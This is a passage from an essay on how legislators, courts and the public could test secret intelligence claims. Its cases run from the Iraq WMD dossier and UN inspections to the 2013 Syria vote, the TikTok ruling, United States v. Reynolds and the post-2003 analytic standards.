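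Officials mentioned those forward stores in a draft of their classified assessment, which would have given readers a clue about the kind of weapon involved. They deleted the phrase because the stores did not appear in the MI6 report, and so removed the analysts' explanation of what the source's words probably meant. Nobody restored that explanation for the dossier, which mentions the 45 minutes four times. As Salon (2004) pointed out, a reader could think that Saddam was able to fire missiles at Israel or Cyprus within that time. The committee saw little new in the real claim, since earlier conflicts had shown that Iraq could use battlefield chemical weapons quickly.

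Brian Jones led the section on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the Defence Intelligence Staff, which worked for the Ministry of Defence. When he came back from holiday on 18 September, his staff were commenting on successive drafts at great speed. They thought "we judge" was too strong an introduction to the 45-minute claim and wanted "intelligence suggests" instead, but they did not ask for the claim to be removed. The Hutton Inquiry, a judge's investigation into the circumstances of the weapons expert David Kelly's death, heard about a Defence Intelligence memorandum of 20 September. Its author complained that the drafters had reported the claim "as fact" although it came from a single source.

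British officials kept the words that their American counterparts deleted, but their own specialists still thought the claim was overstated. Knowing that there was only one report, and that it probably concerned battlefield weapons, would have helped readers more than those words.

Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of MI6, told the Hutton Inquiry that the complaint about relying on a single source bemused him, because much high-quality intelligence comes from one. That is a reasonable defence of single sources in general, but readers of the dossier could not check this source's record as he could. Lord Butler later described the information as third-hand, and his review cast doubt on the whole line of reporting, as Symons (2004), a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament.

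Jones also objected that the drafters wrote too confidently about Iraq's production of chemical agents. His superiors thought a new report justified that confidence, but Jones and his staff had no access to the report. Although he was a government specialist working on secret intelligence, he could no more check this evidence than the public could. The Butler Review found that the few people able to make an all-round technical judgment of the report never saw it. According to The Independent, the review concluded that Jones had been right to raise both concerns.

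The public version also left out a caveat that could not have endangered any source. The first draft of Blair's foreword stated that he was not claiming Saddam could launch a nuclear attack on London, because Saddam could not. The Intelligence and Security Committee called the removal of this sentence "unfortunate". The committee also found that officials had toned down some passages between 10 and 19 September, so not every change made the claims stronger. But the classified assessment of 9 September began with a warning that "intelligence remains limited", while Blair used the words "extensive, detailed and authoritative" when he presented the dossier to the Commons. Butler thought this may have reinforced the impression that the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was, PBS (2004) reported.

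### Powell's photographs

In his February 2003 speech to the UN Security Council, Colin Powell showed some of the evidence. Before the speech, he had spent several days with analysts at the CIA and asked for solid intelligence, and the State Department's own analysts had marked 38 items in a draft as weak or unsubstantiated. The drafters removed or changed 28 of them, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Even so, the committee concluded that much of what the CIA had supplied or cleared for the speech was "overstated, misleading, or incorrect".

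Some of it was misleading because of what it left out. Powell said that Iraq had tried to buy a plant for making magnets of the same weight as those in its old centrifuges. Two of the old designs did use magnets of about that weight, but of a different and stronger alloy. The Energy Department knew of no centrifuge that could use such light magnets made of the alloy Iraq now had in mind. In another passage Powell said "we know from sources" that a missile brigade was hiding biological warheads among palm trees. The agencies could show the committee only one report of this, and State Department analysts had called it highly questionable two days before the speech. (He was on firmer ground in saying that Saddam had authorized commanders to use chemical weapons, which new reports did support.)

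The Council could see the photographs but had no way to interpret them. One showed trucks at a vaccine institute in Amiriyah two days before UN inspections resumed, and Powell said that such a convoy was something "we almost never see at this facility". Checking that claim required a long series of earlier pictures. An analyst at the imagery agency who had reviewed such a series thought the activity was routine, and several colleagues agreed. The agency's official view was that the activity was unusual. The agency had no procedure for independently reviewing such disagreements, and nobody told Powell about this one.

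Powell also claimed that Iraq had scraped away the ground at Al Musayyib to conceal traces of chemical weapons. The imagery analysts had reported that grading the soil was a common precaution against fire at ammunition depots, though it could also hide evidence. Powell could have mentioned the fire precaution without revealing anything more about American satellites, because he was already showing the Council the satellite pictures.

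## Could the Iraq claims be checked without the secret evidence?

Nobody at the Security Council could question Colin Powell's informants in February 2003, but by then UN inspectors had spent ten weeks visiting the kinds of places the informants had described. The chief inspectors reported to the Council in public. By mid-March, their reports gave good reason to doubt that Iraq was building a nuclear weapon, and some reason to doubt the other claims.

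The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA, led by Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for nuclear work. Inspections began on 27 November 2002, and Blix later said that Iraq never refused his teams entry to a site.

### What the inspectors found

Blix told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), a British public investigation of the war, that UNMOVIC made about 700 inspections at 500 sites before it left on 18 March 2003, and found no weapons of mass destruction. His figure for sites may be too high. By the end of February, UNMOVIC had made more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, all without notice, according to a UN summary on the news site Scoop.

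The inspectors confirmed the American claim that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the UN's range limit, but they did not confirm the American claims that later proved false. Iraq had declared the missile and insisted that it kept within the limit, but UNMOVIC's panel of experts calculated that it did not. Iraq had destroyed 34 of the missiles under supervision by 7 March, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003). The inspectors had also made a less important find in January, when they came across empty chemical warheads at a site Iraq had declared. Blix wondered whether these were part of a much larger hidden stock, but as his teams found only more fragments, he came to think they were the last remnants of a stock that was long gone.

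Blix's teams could also test the agencies' sources without knowing who the sources were. Intelligence agencies suggested about 100 places to search, and UNMOVIC's inspectors had time to visit about 30 (Blix has also said around three dozen, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information*). They found illegally imported missile engines and a stash of nuclear documents, but no weapons of mass destruction. Britain alone supplied intelligence on 19 sites. UNMOVIC visited seven, examined part of another and used ground-penetrating radar at a ninth, according to the Iraq Inquiry's report. British witnesses told the Inquiry that four in ten tips had been hits, but Blix questioned what those tips had found.

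Blix thought that London and Washington should have concluded that their sources were poor. Checking 30 sites out of 100 is a limited test, and Iraq could have moved weapons before the inspectors arrived. Still, an inspector can check an informant's claim about a site by going there, without knowing who the informant is. The public had only hints of these results at the time. Blix told Tony Blair privately on 20 February that intelligence had led to "any result at all" at only three sites. At the Council on 7 March, he said more diplomatically that he would rather have twice as much high-quality information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

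At the same meeting he reported on the search for the mobile biological plants that Curveball had described. Inspectors had found mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, but nothing forbidden. They had also used radar to look for underground factories and stores and found none. Neither search was complete, since UNMOVIC was still working out how to make random checks of road traffic.

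In the same conversation with Blair, Blix said he still tended to think that Iraq was hiding some weapons, and he was particularly worried that anthrax might be missing. He later complained to the Iraq Inquiry that people gave him too much credit, because UNMOVIC had only ever said that it had not found any weapons. An outsider who relied on him in March 2003 should have become less sure that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but could not have ruled them out.

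### ElBaradei's report of 7 March

ElBaradei was much firmer about nuclear weapons. His staff had made 218 inspections at 141 sites, according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. They had sampled the air, driven radiation detectors about 2,000 kilometres in three weeks, and visited buildings that satellite images showed were new or rebuilt since 1998. They found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its programme. The country's industry had decayed badly at most sites as foreign support ended and skilled staff left.

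Iraq gave the IAEA design documents, purchase records and minutes of committee meetings about the aluminium tubes, and its engineers answered questions. The records and answers explained the tight manufacturing tolerances that had impressed the CIA. Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a small number of imported rockets. Their copies worked badly, and over the years several committees took up the project and each changed the specifications.

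Iraq could have doctored those papers, but ElBaradei had a second argument that did not rely on them. A team of international experts on making centrifuges thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have managed the redesign needed to use these tubes. Iraq also could not easily have made better tubes, because it had poor equipment for shaping aluminium cylinders and little experience of doing so.

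Powell replied that experts in a European country had found the tubes' tolerances at least 50 per cent tighter than usual for rocket casings. This might have shown that the tubes were unusually precise for rockets, but not that they were suitable for centrifuges. Powell also did not address the explanation ElBaradei had just offered for the precision.

ElBaradei also declared the Niger documents "not authentic". The IAEA had compared their form, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government, and outside experts had agreed with its conclusion. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the American government had given the agency copies on 4 February, so the public learned of the forgery about a month later. The United States had held the documents for nearly four months before handing them over, much longer than the IAEA took to check them.

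The IAEA could not dismiss Britain's other intelligence about African uranium in the same way without seeing it. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blair and his foreign secretary, Jack Straw, said that Britain had passed on all the relevant intelligence it owned. That wording does not cover intelligence that an ally had shared with Britain but did not allow it to pass on.

### Public doubts before the war

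Some people publicly questioned the evidence before the inspectors arrived. In September 2002, David Albright, a physicist and former inspector who ran the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, argued that the tubes were not clearly meant for centrifuges. He also pointed out that government experts disagreed. A careful newspaper reader could therefore have learned of the dispute weeks before Congress voted.

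That autumn, Jonathan Landay and Warren Strobel of the Knight Ridder newspaper group reported that some intelligence officers, soldiers and diplomats had misgivings about the administration's case. Most of these officials would not give their names, so readers who believed them were again trusting people they could not question. But an official who contradicts his own government in private usually has less to gain than one who supports it in public. Knight Ridder owned no newspaper in Washington or New York, which probably limited the stories' influence.

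Foreign governments were more opposed to the war than they were sceptical about the weapons. At the Security Council on 7 March 2003, the French foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, argued that the inspections were leading Iraq to rid itself of its weapons of mass destruction. China's foreign minister spoke of destroying them. Syria's Farouk al-Shara came closer to doubting that they existed, and called it "somewhat naïve" to claim that a war would uncover weapons the inspectors could not find. An outsider who counted governments' views would therefore have found plenty of support for waiting, but not much for the view that Iraq had no such weapons.

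### Why the checks changed so little

Iraq's denials were almost useless as evidence because it had deceived inspectors before. It had hidden its biological weapons programme from them for four years after the 1991 war. It then kept changing its figures, declaring 1,200 bombs of one type and later 1,550. UNMOVIC had compiled its unresolved questions in a 167-page document, and Powell told the Council that it recorded "12 years of lies, deception and failure to come clean". Straw drew a similar conclusion after reading it. Blix objected that most of it concerned the 1990s. He told the Council that it contained much less about the years after 1998 because nobody had much information about them.

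Many of the open questions came from a method Blix calls "material balance", in which inspectors started with what Iraq had possessed, subtracted what it had used or destroyed, and asked what had become of the rest. The method depends on accurate records, and Iraq had destroyed many weapons in 1991 without outside observers. Blix had assumed that the Iraqis were excellent bookkeepers, so he became suspicious when their figures did not add up. He later recognized that they had buried some things hurriedly without keeping a full record. The Iraqis also had reasons other than hiding weapons to be evasive. According to Blix, postwar investigators apparently learned that Iraqis had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces and were afraid to admit it.

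American officials also treated the lack of discoveries as a sign of Iraqi bad faith. Powell told the Council that if Iraq truly wanted to disarm, it would present its mobile laboratories without inspectors having to search for them, and inspectors would not need a large programme to look for underground facilities "that we know exist". But if Iraq had no mobile laboratories, it could not have presented any. Britain, trying to win more time, proposed a list of tasks by which the Council could measure Iraq's cooperation, including one about the mobile laboratories. Blix supported the plan but later asked how Iraq could have complied.

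Powell's legal argument was stronger. In Resolution 1441 the Council had demanded immediate, unconditional and active cooperation, and Blix conceded that Iraq's had not been immediate. Iraq began to volunteer names of witnesses and dig up old bombs only in February, as an army gathered on its borders. But Iraq could have broken the resolution without having weapons, because a government with nothing to hide could still be slow, proud and frightened of its own leader. Powell inferred that Iraq had weapons from its failure to comply, without much evidence for that inference.

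The secret intelligence gave leaders a reason to discount what inspectors reported. Blix warned Blair on 20 February that it would be "paradoxical and absurd" to invade with 250,000 men and "find very little". Blair answered that "our intelligence was clear" that Saddam had rebuilt his weapons programme, according to the Iraq Inquiry's report. He was using the intelligence to judge the inspections, which were the best available way to check it. The Inquiry also recounts that Sir Richard Dearlove had advised three days earlier that inspections might never produce conclusive physical evidence. That advice was reasonable, but it also prepared ministers to draw no conclusions from a search that found no weapons.

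By then there was little time to reconsider. Blix thought the military build-up had persuaded Iraq to admit the inspectors, but once the force approached 250,000 men he considered the war "almost unstoppable". Summer heat would soon make fighting harder. Blix told the Council that the main remaining tasks would take months. He suggested to Powell that inspections continue until about mid-April, but Powell said that was too late.

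### The programme that inspectors missed

Defenders of the war had a serious argument for doubting the inspectors. Powell reminded the Security Council that in 1991 the IAEA had been "just days away" from concluding that Iraq had no nuclear programme, when it had a large one. He suggested that because inspectors had missed that programme, their failure to find anything in 2003 should not reassure anyone.

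This was a good reason for caution, but inspections had changed. Under the old system, inspectors could enter only places that a government had declared. In 2003 they could go anywhere without warning, and they had learned to detect nuclear work from tiny traces in air, water and plants. A bomb programme also needs a chain of large facilities, so inspectors who find one part know what to look for next. Blix considered nuclear weapons the easiest kind to find and biological weapons probably the hardest. Powell's objection was therefore weakest for the nuclear programme, the example he chose, and strongest for biological weapons, which Iraq had concealed even from inspectors with broad powers.

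Inspectors could also have missed small items anywhere, such as computer files or a centrifuge prototype. But Blair and Bush had not based their case for war on items that small.

### Secret sources and untestable claims

A claim based on a secret source can still have consequences that other people can observe. Curveball's name was secret, but if he was telling the truth, Iraq had laboratories on trucks. If the CIA was right about the tubes, Iraq needed a workable way to turn them into centrifuges. If the Niger letters were real, they should have resembled other letters from Niger's government. Inspectors could investigate each claim without meeting an informant, although they needed the Niger letters themselves. By 7 March, their findings had counted against several of the claims.

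Other claims have no consequences that anyone could observe in time to matter, so publishing every source would not make them easy to test. A claimant can also make a testable claim untestable by explaining away each failed test. Inspectors might find a hidden laboratory, but if the claimant treats every empty site as evidence of how well Iraq hides things, no search can count against the claim.

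Before the invasion, the American and British governments said that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction. After the war, the justification shifted toward a claim that was harder to check. In January 2010 Blair told the Inquiry that invading was right even if there was only a "possibility that [Saddam] could develop weapons of mass destruction", Associated Press (2010) reported. No inspector could have disproved that possibility, though monitors who stayed in Iraq might have noticed if Saddam started to rebuild. Blix doubted that either Bush or Blair could have persuaded his legislature to authorize a war on those grounds.

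## What have legislators and courts done with evidence the public could not see?

Congress finished voting on the war on 11 October 2002, more than six weeks before inspectors returned to Iraq, so its members could not check the agencies' claims against new inspections. They had received the full estimate, including its dissents, about ten days before the vote. Voters did not have access to it, and most members did not read it.

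### Who read the 2002 estimate?

Copies of the 92-page intelligence estimate on Iraq sat in two vaults on Capitol Hill, under armed guard. Any member who came in person, without staff, could read one, according to OODA Loop (2004), a security news site that reposted the opening of a Washington Post report. Aides who looked after the documents told the Post that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. But in a 2007 survey in The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 senators said they had read the estimate before voting.

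Nobody can now establish how many senators read the document. The Hill thought the Post had taken its figure from logs that senators signed, but the Post had cited aides, and the Intelligence Committee told The Hill that no record existed. A former senior staff member was still certain that fewer than ten senators had read the document. In *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, Brooks Jackson suspects that the figure of 22 is inflated, because by 2007 it was embarrassing to admit having voted on a war without reading the evidence.

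That probably explains part of the gap, but the aides may also have missed some readers. All but one of the Democrats on the Intelligence Committee recalled reading the estimate, and those eight already exceed the aides' total. Committee members had other chances to see the text, and aides guarding a vault might not have counted them. Even Senator Russ Feingold, who was not on the committee, saw a draft at a closed hearing. Senators may also have meant different things by "read". Ben Nelson of Nebraska said he had read the parts he thought most important. Even if all 22 were telling the truth, fewer than one senator in four read the whole document.

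The secure room was an obstacle, mainly because of the rule about staff. The Hill reported that aides with clearances could see the estimate, but NPR's *Graham* (2007) reported that it was too secret even for Senator Hillary Clinton's senior staff. A senator without a cleared aide had to work through an argument about centrifuges without help. Still, the estimate was 92 pages long and could be read in an afternoon, and many senators skipped it because they thought they already knew what was in it. John Kerry said he had read the summary and got the rest "straight" from senior officials in person. According to PolitiFact, Clinton said that the people who wrote the estimate had fully briefed her and that she had also consulted outside experts.

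A briefing can be more useful than a document because senators can ask questions. But the officials senators remembered briefing them included Colin Powell and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who were making the administration's case for war. The document included the State Department's dissent, which administration officials could choose not to mention in a briefing.

The Senate passed the resolution by 77 votes to 23 and the House by 296 to 133, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Some in Congress Rethinking War Vote Based on False Data* (2004). Only one Republican senator voted against it. Eight of the 22 senators who said they had read the estimate were Republicans, so at least seven of them voted for war. Jay Rockefeller and Dianne Feinstein, two of the Democratic readers on the Intelligence Committee, did too, so at least nine of the 22 supported the resolution after reading the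 dissents. Senator Pat Roberts said the estimate had convinced him that Saddam had the weapons, while Patrick Leahy said it gave him enough reason to vote no.

These votes can't show how much reading mattered, because nobody knows how the same senators would have voted otherwise. In July 2004, after the Senate Intelligence Committee had reported that the assessments were wrong, the Los Angeles Times went further and asked senators whether accurate intelligence would have changed their votes. Feinstein, Rockefeller and John Breaux said or implied that it would have turned them against the resolution. John McCain, Susan Collins and Richard Lugar thought they would still have backed it. Twenty-eight supporters would have had to change sides to defeat the resolution, so a little more time reading the classified assessments would probably not have been enough.

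### Why Bob Graham voted no

Graham, the Intelligence Committee's chairman, read the estimate and had helped to force the agencies to write it. He and his colleagues had asked George Tenet for estimates on Iraq's weapons, the likely course of an invasion and the occupation. Tenet said that none existed and agreed only to the one on weapons, as Graham recalled in the St. Petersburg Times' *Rushing Past Warning Signs* (2007). Congress therefore voted on the war with an estimate of Iraq's weapons but without one of the invasion or occupation.

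When the document arrived, Graham noticed the dissents about the aluminium tubes and asked Tenet where the information came from. Tenet told him that the main sources were Iraqi exiles. Graham thought they had an obvious interest in an American invasion, since many could not go home without one. He then asked who in the American government had verified what they said, and by his account the answer was nobody. (In a 2006 interview, Frontline's *Sen. Bob Graham*, he remembered the exchange a little differently. There Tenet called the sources reliable but admitted that no Americans in Iraq could check them.)

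These were excellent questions, and Graham could ask them without knowing anything about centrifuges, but they did not lead him to the worst error. When asked in the same interview about the mobile laboratories and the chemical and biological weapons, he said, "I accepted that", and explained that there had been no particular dissent. The biological claim rested on Curveball, an unvetted exile of the kind that worried Graham. Graham used dissents to find weak evidence. That worked for the tubes, which experts had argued about for a year, but it could not reveal a mistake that all the agencies shared.

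Graham also had reasons for his vote besides the estimate. In February 2002 General Tommy Franks had told him privately the military was already moving people and aircraft away from Afghanistan to prepare for Iraq. He thought finishing the war against al-Qaeda mattered more, which gave him a reason to oppose an invasion even if Saddam had the weapons.

Graham had read the secret text but could not tell voters how it differed from the public version. He told Frontline that the rules "prohibited" senators from saying anything about it. He warned the Senate that supporters of the resolution would have "blood on their hands", but he did not give the evidence behind his warning. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's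 record. But the chamber can still discipline a member who does this, and the agencies may stop trusting him with secrets, which gives senators who expect to need future briefings good reason to keep quiet.

Getting evidence released lawfully was slow. In the Congressional Record's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report* (2004), Senator Carl Levin described waiting for the CIA to give an unclassified answer about an alleged meeting involving Iraqi intelligence. The CIA answered in the summer of 2004, more than a year after the invasion. Two years later the committee published further reports on Iraq with passages blacked out, and Levin complained that the public was still not getting the full picture. Senator Ron Wyden asked the Public Interest Declassification Board, which could only give advice, to judge whether officials had withheld too much. According to the Federation of American Scientists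 (FAS, 2006), this was the first such request from a member of Congress.

### The Commons vote on Syria

Britain's House of Commons faced a similar choice on 29 August 2013, eight days after a chemical weapons attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburbs. David Cameron, the Prime Minister, wanted support in principle for a military response. According to the official record, Hansard's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), he told MPs that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" the well of public opinion, and he tried to make a case that did not depend on secrets. At least 95 videos showed the attack or its victims. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had reported that three hospitals received about 3,600 patients with matching symptoms in three hours.

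Cameron also published a letter from the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, with the committee's key judgments attached. *Syria* (2013) set out the committee's reasoning in a way that the Iraq dossier had not. The committee thought it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. It had high confidence in all its judgments except the one about why the government would launch so large an attack when UN investigators were already in the country. It argued mainly by elimination, saying that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons at least 14 times before and that no opposition group could have mounted an attack on that scale. A reader could dispute either claim without seeing a secret file, although the count of earlier attacks drew partly on intelligence.

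The committee still withheld a "limited but growing" body of intelligence pointing to the Syrian government. Some of it was so sensitive that the letter stated only that Cameron had seen it all. Before the House voted that evening, one MP asked Cameron whether he would show it to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members could read top-secret material and were divided over intervention. Cameron said he was happy to consider the request. He added that he did not want to turn individual pieces of intelligence into a "quasi-religious cult", as perhaps happened over Iraq.

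MPs first voted 332 to 220 against a Labour amendment that would have required "compelling evidence" of Syrian guilt before any action (UK Parliament, *House of Commons debate on Syria*, 2013). They then rejected the government's motion by 285 votes to 272. Cameron accepted the result, although the motion had promised a second vote before any British military action. No prime minister had lost a vote on military action since Lord North in 1782 (Strong, *Does Parliament decide on war?*, 2023).

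Distrust of secret intelligence after Iraq only partly explains why MPs rejected military action in Syria. Jack Straw, who had been foreign secretary in 2003, accepted that someone had used chemical weapons and that the Syrian government was probably to blame. In Parallel Parliament's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons Debate* (2013), he says that the failure over Iraq had "raised the bar" for military action, and adds that the evidence about Saddam's weapons had also seemed strong. But he objected mainly that nobody had explained what a limited strike would achieve or what Britain would do if it failed. Many other speakers raised the same questions. Strong attributes the defeat partly to memories of Iraq, but also to political opportunism in the Labour Party and to Cameron's "woolly strategic thinking".

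Letting the cleared committee read the remaining intelligence would not have answered those questions about strategy. It might still have changed the result, because only seven MPs needed to switch sides. UN inspectors confirmed the next month that the attackers had used sarin, a nerve agent, though the inspectors' mandate did not allow them to assign blame. Iraq had made MPs warier of a claim much better supported than the one they accepted in 2003. When the Commons debated Syria again in 2018, several MPs said they had miscalculated in the earlier vote.

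MPs debated the strikes after they had happened. Prime Minister Theresa May had ordered them during the Easter recess without asking Parliament, and she told MPs that their job was to hold her to account afterwards. British law did not require her to ask. MPs had been able to demand evidence from Cameron because he had chosen to seek their approval.

### What changed in oversight after 2003

The Syria debate came a few months after Parliament had strengthened the Intelligence and Security Committee through the Justice and Security Act 2013. The Act let Parliament rather than the Prime Minister appoint the committee's members, allowed only ministers, and no longer agency heads, to refuse them sensitive information, and gave the committee a clear power to examine past operations. The committee still could not insist on seeing intelligence about a decision the government was still making, so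 the reform helped more with inquiries than with votes. After Cameron authorized a drone strike on a British member of Islamic State in Syria in 2015, the committee investigated and complained that the government had withheld the key papers put to ministers.

American reforms strengthened Congress's claim to intelligence but did not settle whether the executive branch could withhold some of it. Before 2004, the head of the intelligence agencies had to provide intelligence to Congress "where appropriate", a phrase Congress never defined. Congress dropped those words in that year's intelligence reform act, according to *Congress as a Consumer of Intelligence Information*, a Congressional Research Service memorandum (Cumming, 2005). But the executive branch maintained that it had no duty to share everything, the intelligence committees maintained that it did, and no court had ever ruled on the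 question.

In practice the agencies did not routinely show Congress the identities of sources, the methods of collection, raw reports or the President's daily briefing. Officials worried about leaks and argued that it would be "dangerous" for a member to make policy from a raw report without knowing the context. That concern is fair, since a single report from Curveball would have impressed almost anyone. But a legislator who sees only finished analysis cannot find out that a hundred reports came from one man. The intelligence committees have sometimes obtained raw reports to check an estimate, so such checks are possible when members insist.

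Two other American changes dealt with narrower weaknesses. In 2004 the Senate abolished the eight-year limit on serving on its Intelligence Committee, which had forced members to leave about when they began to know the subject. In 2010 Congress required the President to give every member of the two intelligence committees at least a general description of any covert operation that he had fully disclosed only to the Gang of Eight. The Senate, unlike the House, has also let each senator choose one personal aide to have access to the most sensitive material.

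These rules depend heavily on cooperation. In October 2001 President Bush, reportedly furious about leaks, restricted classified briefings to the Gang of Eight, and he relented only after Graham telephoned him and their staffs negotiated. The Trump administration also cited leaks in June 2025, when it said it would limit what it shared with Congress after an early assessment of American strikes on Iran leaked. Trump cited them again in January 2026 to explain why Congress had no advance notice of the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Leaks do happen, but an administration that controls access can use them to justify excluding critics along with leakers.

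### When readers disagree about the same evidence

A dispute in late 2025 shows that legislators may still disagree after seeing evidence in private, even when it is short and needs little technical knowledge. On 2 September the American military attacked a boat in the Caribbean that it said was carrying drugs, then killed two survivors in a second attack. In December an admiral showed senior members of Congress a video of the strikes in a closed session. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said afterwards that the two men had been trying to right the boat and carry on. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said they were in clear distress and had no way to escape. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then refused to release the full video to the public.

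Cotton and Himes agreed that the video existed and roughly on what it showed, so voters could learn that much. But on the point that mattered most to the legality of the second attack, each voter could only side with the politician he already trusted. Two opposed viewers are still better than one, since each has a reason to correct anything the other invents. If both had described the survivors the same way, an outsider would have had good reason to believe them. Because they disagreed, outsiders could infer that the video did not clearly support either party's account, which was useful but less than the public needed to know.

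A document such as the 2002 estimate is harder for legislators to judge than a video. They would need an engineer to examine the tubes, weeks to compare them with Iraqi rockets, and permission to publish the result. Graham had none of these, even though he had better access than almost any other senator.

### TikTok and the public record

Legislators again acted on secret briefings in 2024, when Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance, its Chinese parent company, sold it. TikTok had more than 170 million American users. Officials gave members classified briefings on the danger before the main votes, and the law passed with broad support from both parties. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Democrat and a Republican who both thought the threat serious, called on the government to declassify what they had heard. Representative Sara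 Jacobs, a Democrat who voted against the bill, said nothing in her briefing was unique to TikTok.

Jacobs told the public how the secret evidence bore on the claim without disclosing any of it, which Graham had thought impossible. Her statement could not prove she was right, but it was specific enough for her colleagues to deny if they disagreed.

TikTok and some of its users sued, arguing that the law violated their right to free speech. The government gave the courts classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers were not allowed to see. The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and unanimously upheld the law a week later, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. The justices said they had decided the case on the public record, "without reference to the classified evidence" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Classified Evidence in the Tiktok Case*, 2025).

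The government could make its argument about data with few secrets. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the amount of personal information that TikTok collects and on Chinese laws that oblige ByteDance to help with intelligence work. TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it gathered, but argued that China was unlikely to demand it. The Court answered that the government's fear was "at least a reasonable inference based on substantial evidence". The government had also argued that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw on the app. The Court did not need to decide whether that would justify the law, because it thought Congress would have passed the law over the data alone.

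Deciding a case on public evidence still involves some trust. The justices gave "substantial respect" to the government's "informed judgment" on national security, which was presumably based in part on the file they had set aside. They also asked only whether Congress had a reasonable basis for its fear, which is much easier to show than that China was likely to take the data. So although the ruling is good authority for the view that a government can defend a security law in public, it is weak evidence of how large the danger was.

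Donald Trump returned to office three days after the ruling and repeatedly postponed enforcement of the law while his administration sought a sale. He had access to the same secrets as his predecessor, so his delay suggests that he did not think the danger was urgent, though he also had political reasons to keep a popular app running.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result and welcomed the decision not to consider the classified evidence. He wrote separately that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns", since a litigant normally has a chance to show that the evidence against him is untrue. According to Bloomberg Law's *Gorsuch in TikTok Opinion Calls for Action on Secret Evidence*, he called on Congress or the judiciary's rule-making committee to address the problem.

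### The accident report in *United States v. Reynolds*

The Supreme Court was much more willing to accept secrecy in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the case that established the modern state secrets privilege. In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. Nine of the thirteen men aboard died. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

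The Air Force refused to hand over the report, saying this would endanger national security and the development of secret equipment. The trial judge ordered the government to let him read it privately so he could decide whether it contained anything secret. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as established and awarded damages to the widows. An appeals court agreed with him.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that a judge must decide for himself whether the privilege applies but should not automatically insist on seeing the evidence, even alone in his chambers. If the circumstances show a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets, he should not insist on seeing it at all. How hard he presses the government should depend on how badly the other side needs the document. Vinson thought the widows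 could do without the document in this case because the Air Force had offered to let them question the surviving crew. The widows settled for less than the trial judge had awarded.

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and Judith Loether, the daughter of one of the dead engineers, found a copy through the internet in 2000. The report recorded that the Air Force had failed to fit heat shields that its own orders required to reduce the risk of engine fires, which was the kind of fact the widows had needed to prove negligence. It did not describe the secret equipment.

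Loether and other relatives asked the courts to reopen the case, arguing that the Air Force had deceived them. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2005, holding that officials might have meant to protect details of the B-29 itself, which was still in service at the time of the lawsuit, and that the evidence did not meet the very high standard for proving a fraud on the court. That reading of the affidavits is possible, so the report does not prove that anyone lied. But the trial judge had asked to see the report, and he could have read it in his chambers in 1950 without disclosing its contents to the widows or anyone else.

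## Did the reforms after 2003 make intelligence analysis better?

Legislators and judges who can see secret intelligence mostly read finished reports, so they depend on analysts to describe the evidence honestly. After the intelligence failure over Iraq, the American government wrote rules for doing this. Analysts who follow them tell readers far more about sources and doubts than the agencies did in 2002. It is much less clear whether the rules have made analysts right more often, partly because the officials who grade reports do not score them on accuracy.

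Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004, in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the errors over Iraq. The Act created a Director of National Intelligence to lead all the agencies, a job the head of the CIA had previously done while also running the CIA. The new Director's office took over the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates. The Act also required someone to check whether analysts described how reliable their sources were, expressed uncertainty properly, separated evidence from assumptions and considered alternatives. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) quotes these requirements. The Director's office turned them into Intelligence Community Directive 203, which it issued in 2007 and rewrote in 2015.

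### What analysts must do

Under the 2015 text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence), analysis must meet five standards. It must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and it must follow nine tradecraft standards. These require analysts to:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods;
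2. express and explain the uncertainty in their main judgments;
3. distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments;
4. analyse alternative explanations;
5. show why the subject matters to the reader and what follows from it;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain whether a judgment has changed since earlier reports;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use charts, maps and other visual material where appropriate.

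Several of these rules address mistakes in the 2002 estimate. If analysts had been required to describe their sources properly, they could hardly have called Curveball and three single reports "multiple sensitive sources". They would also have had to discuss whether Saddam had destroyed his weapons, because the rules require them to consider alternatives.

Analysts who express a probability in words must use a fixed vocabulary:

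| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
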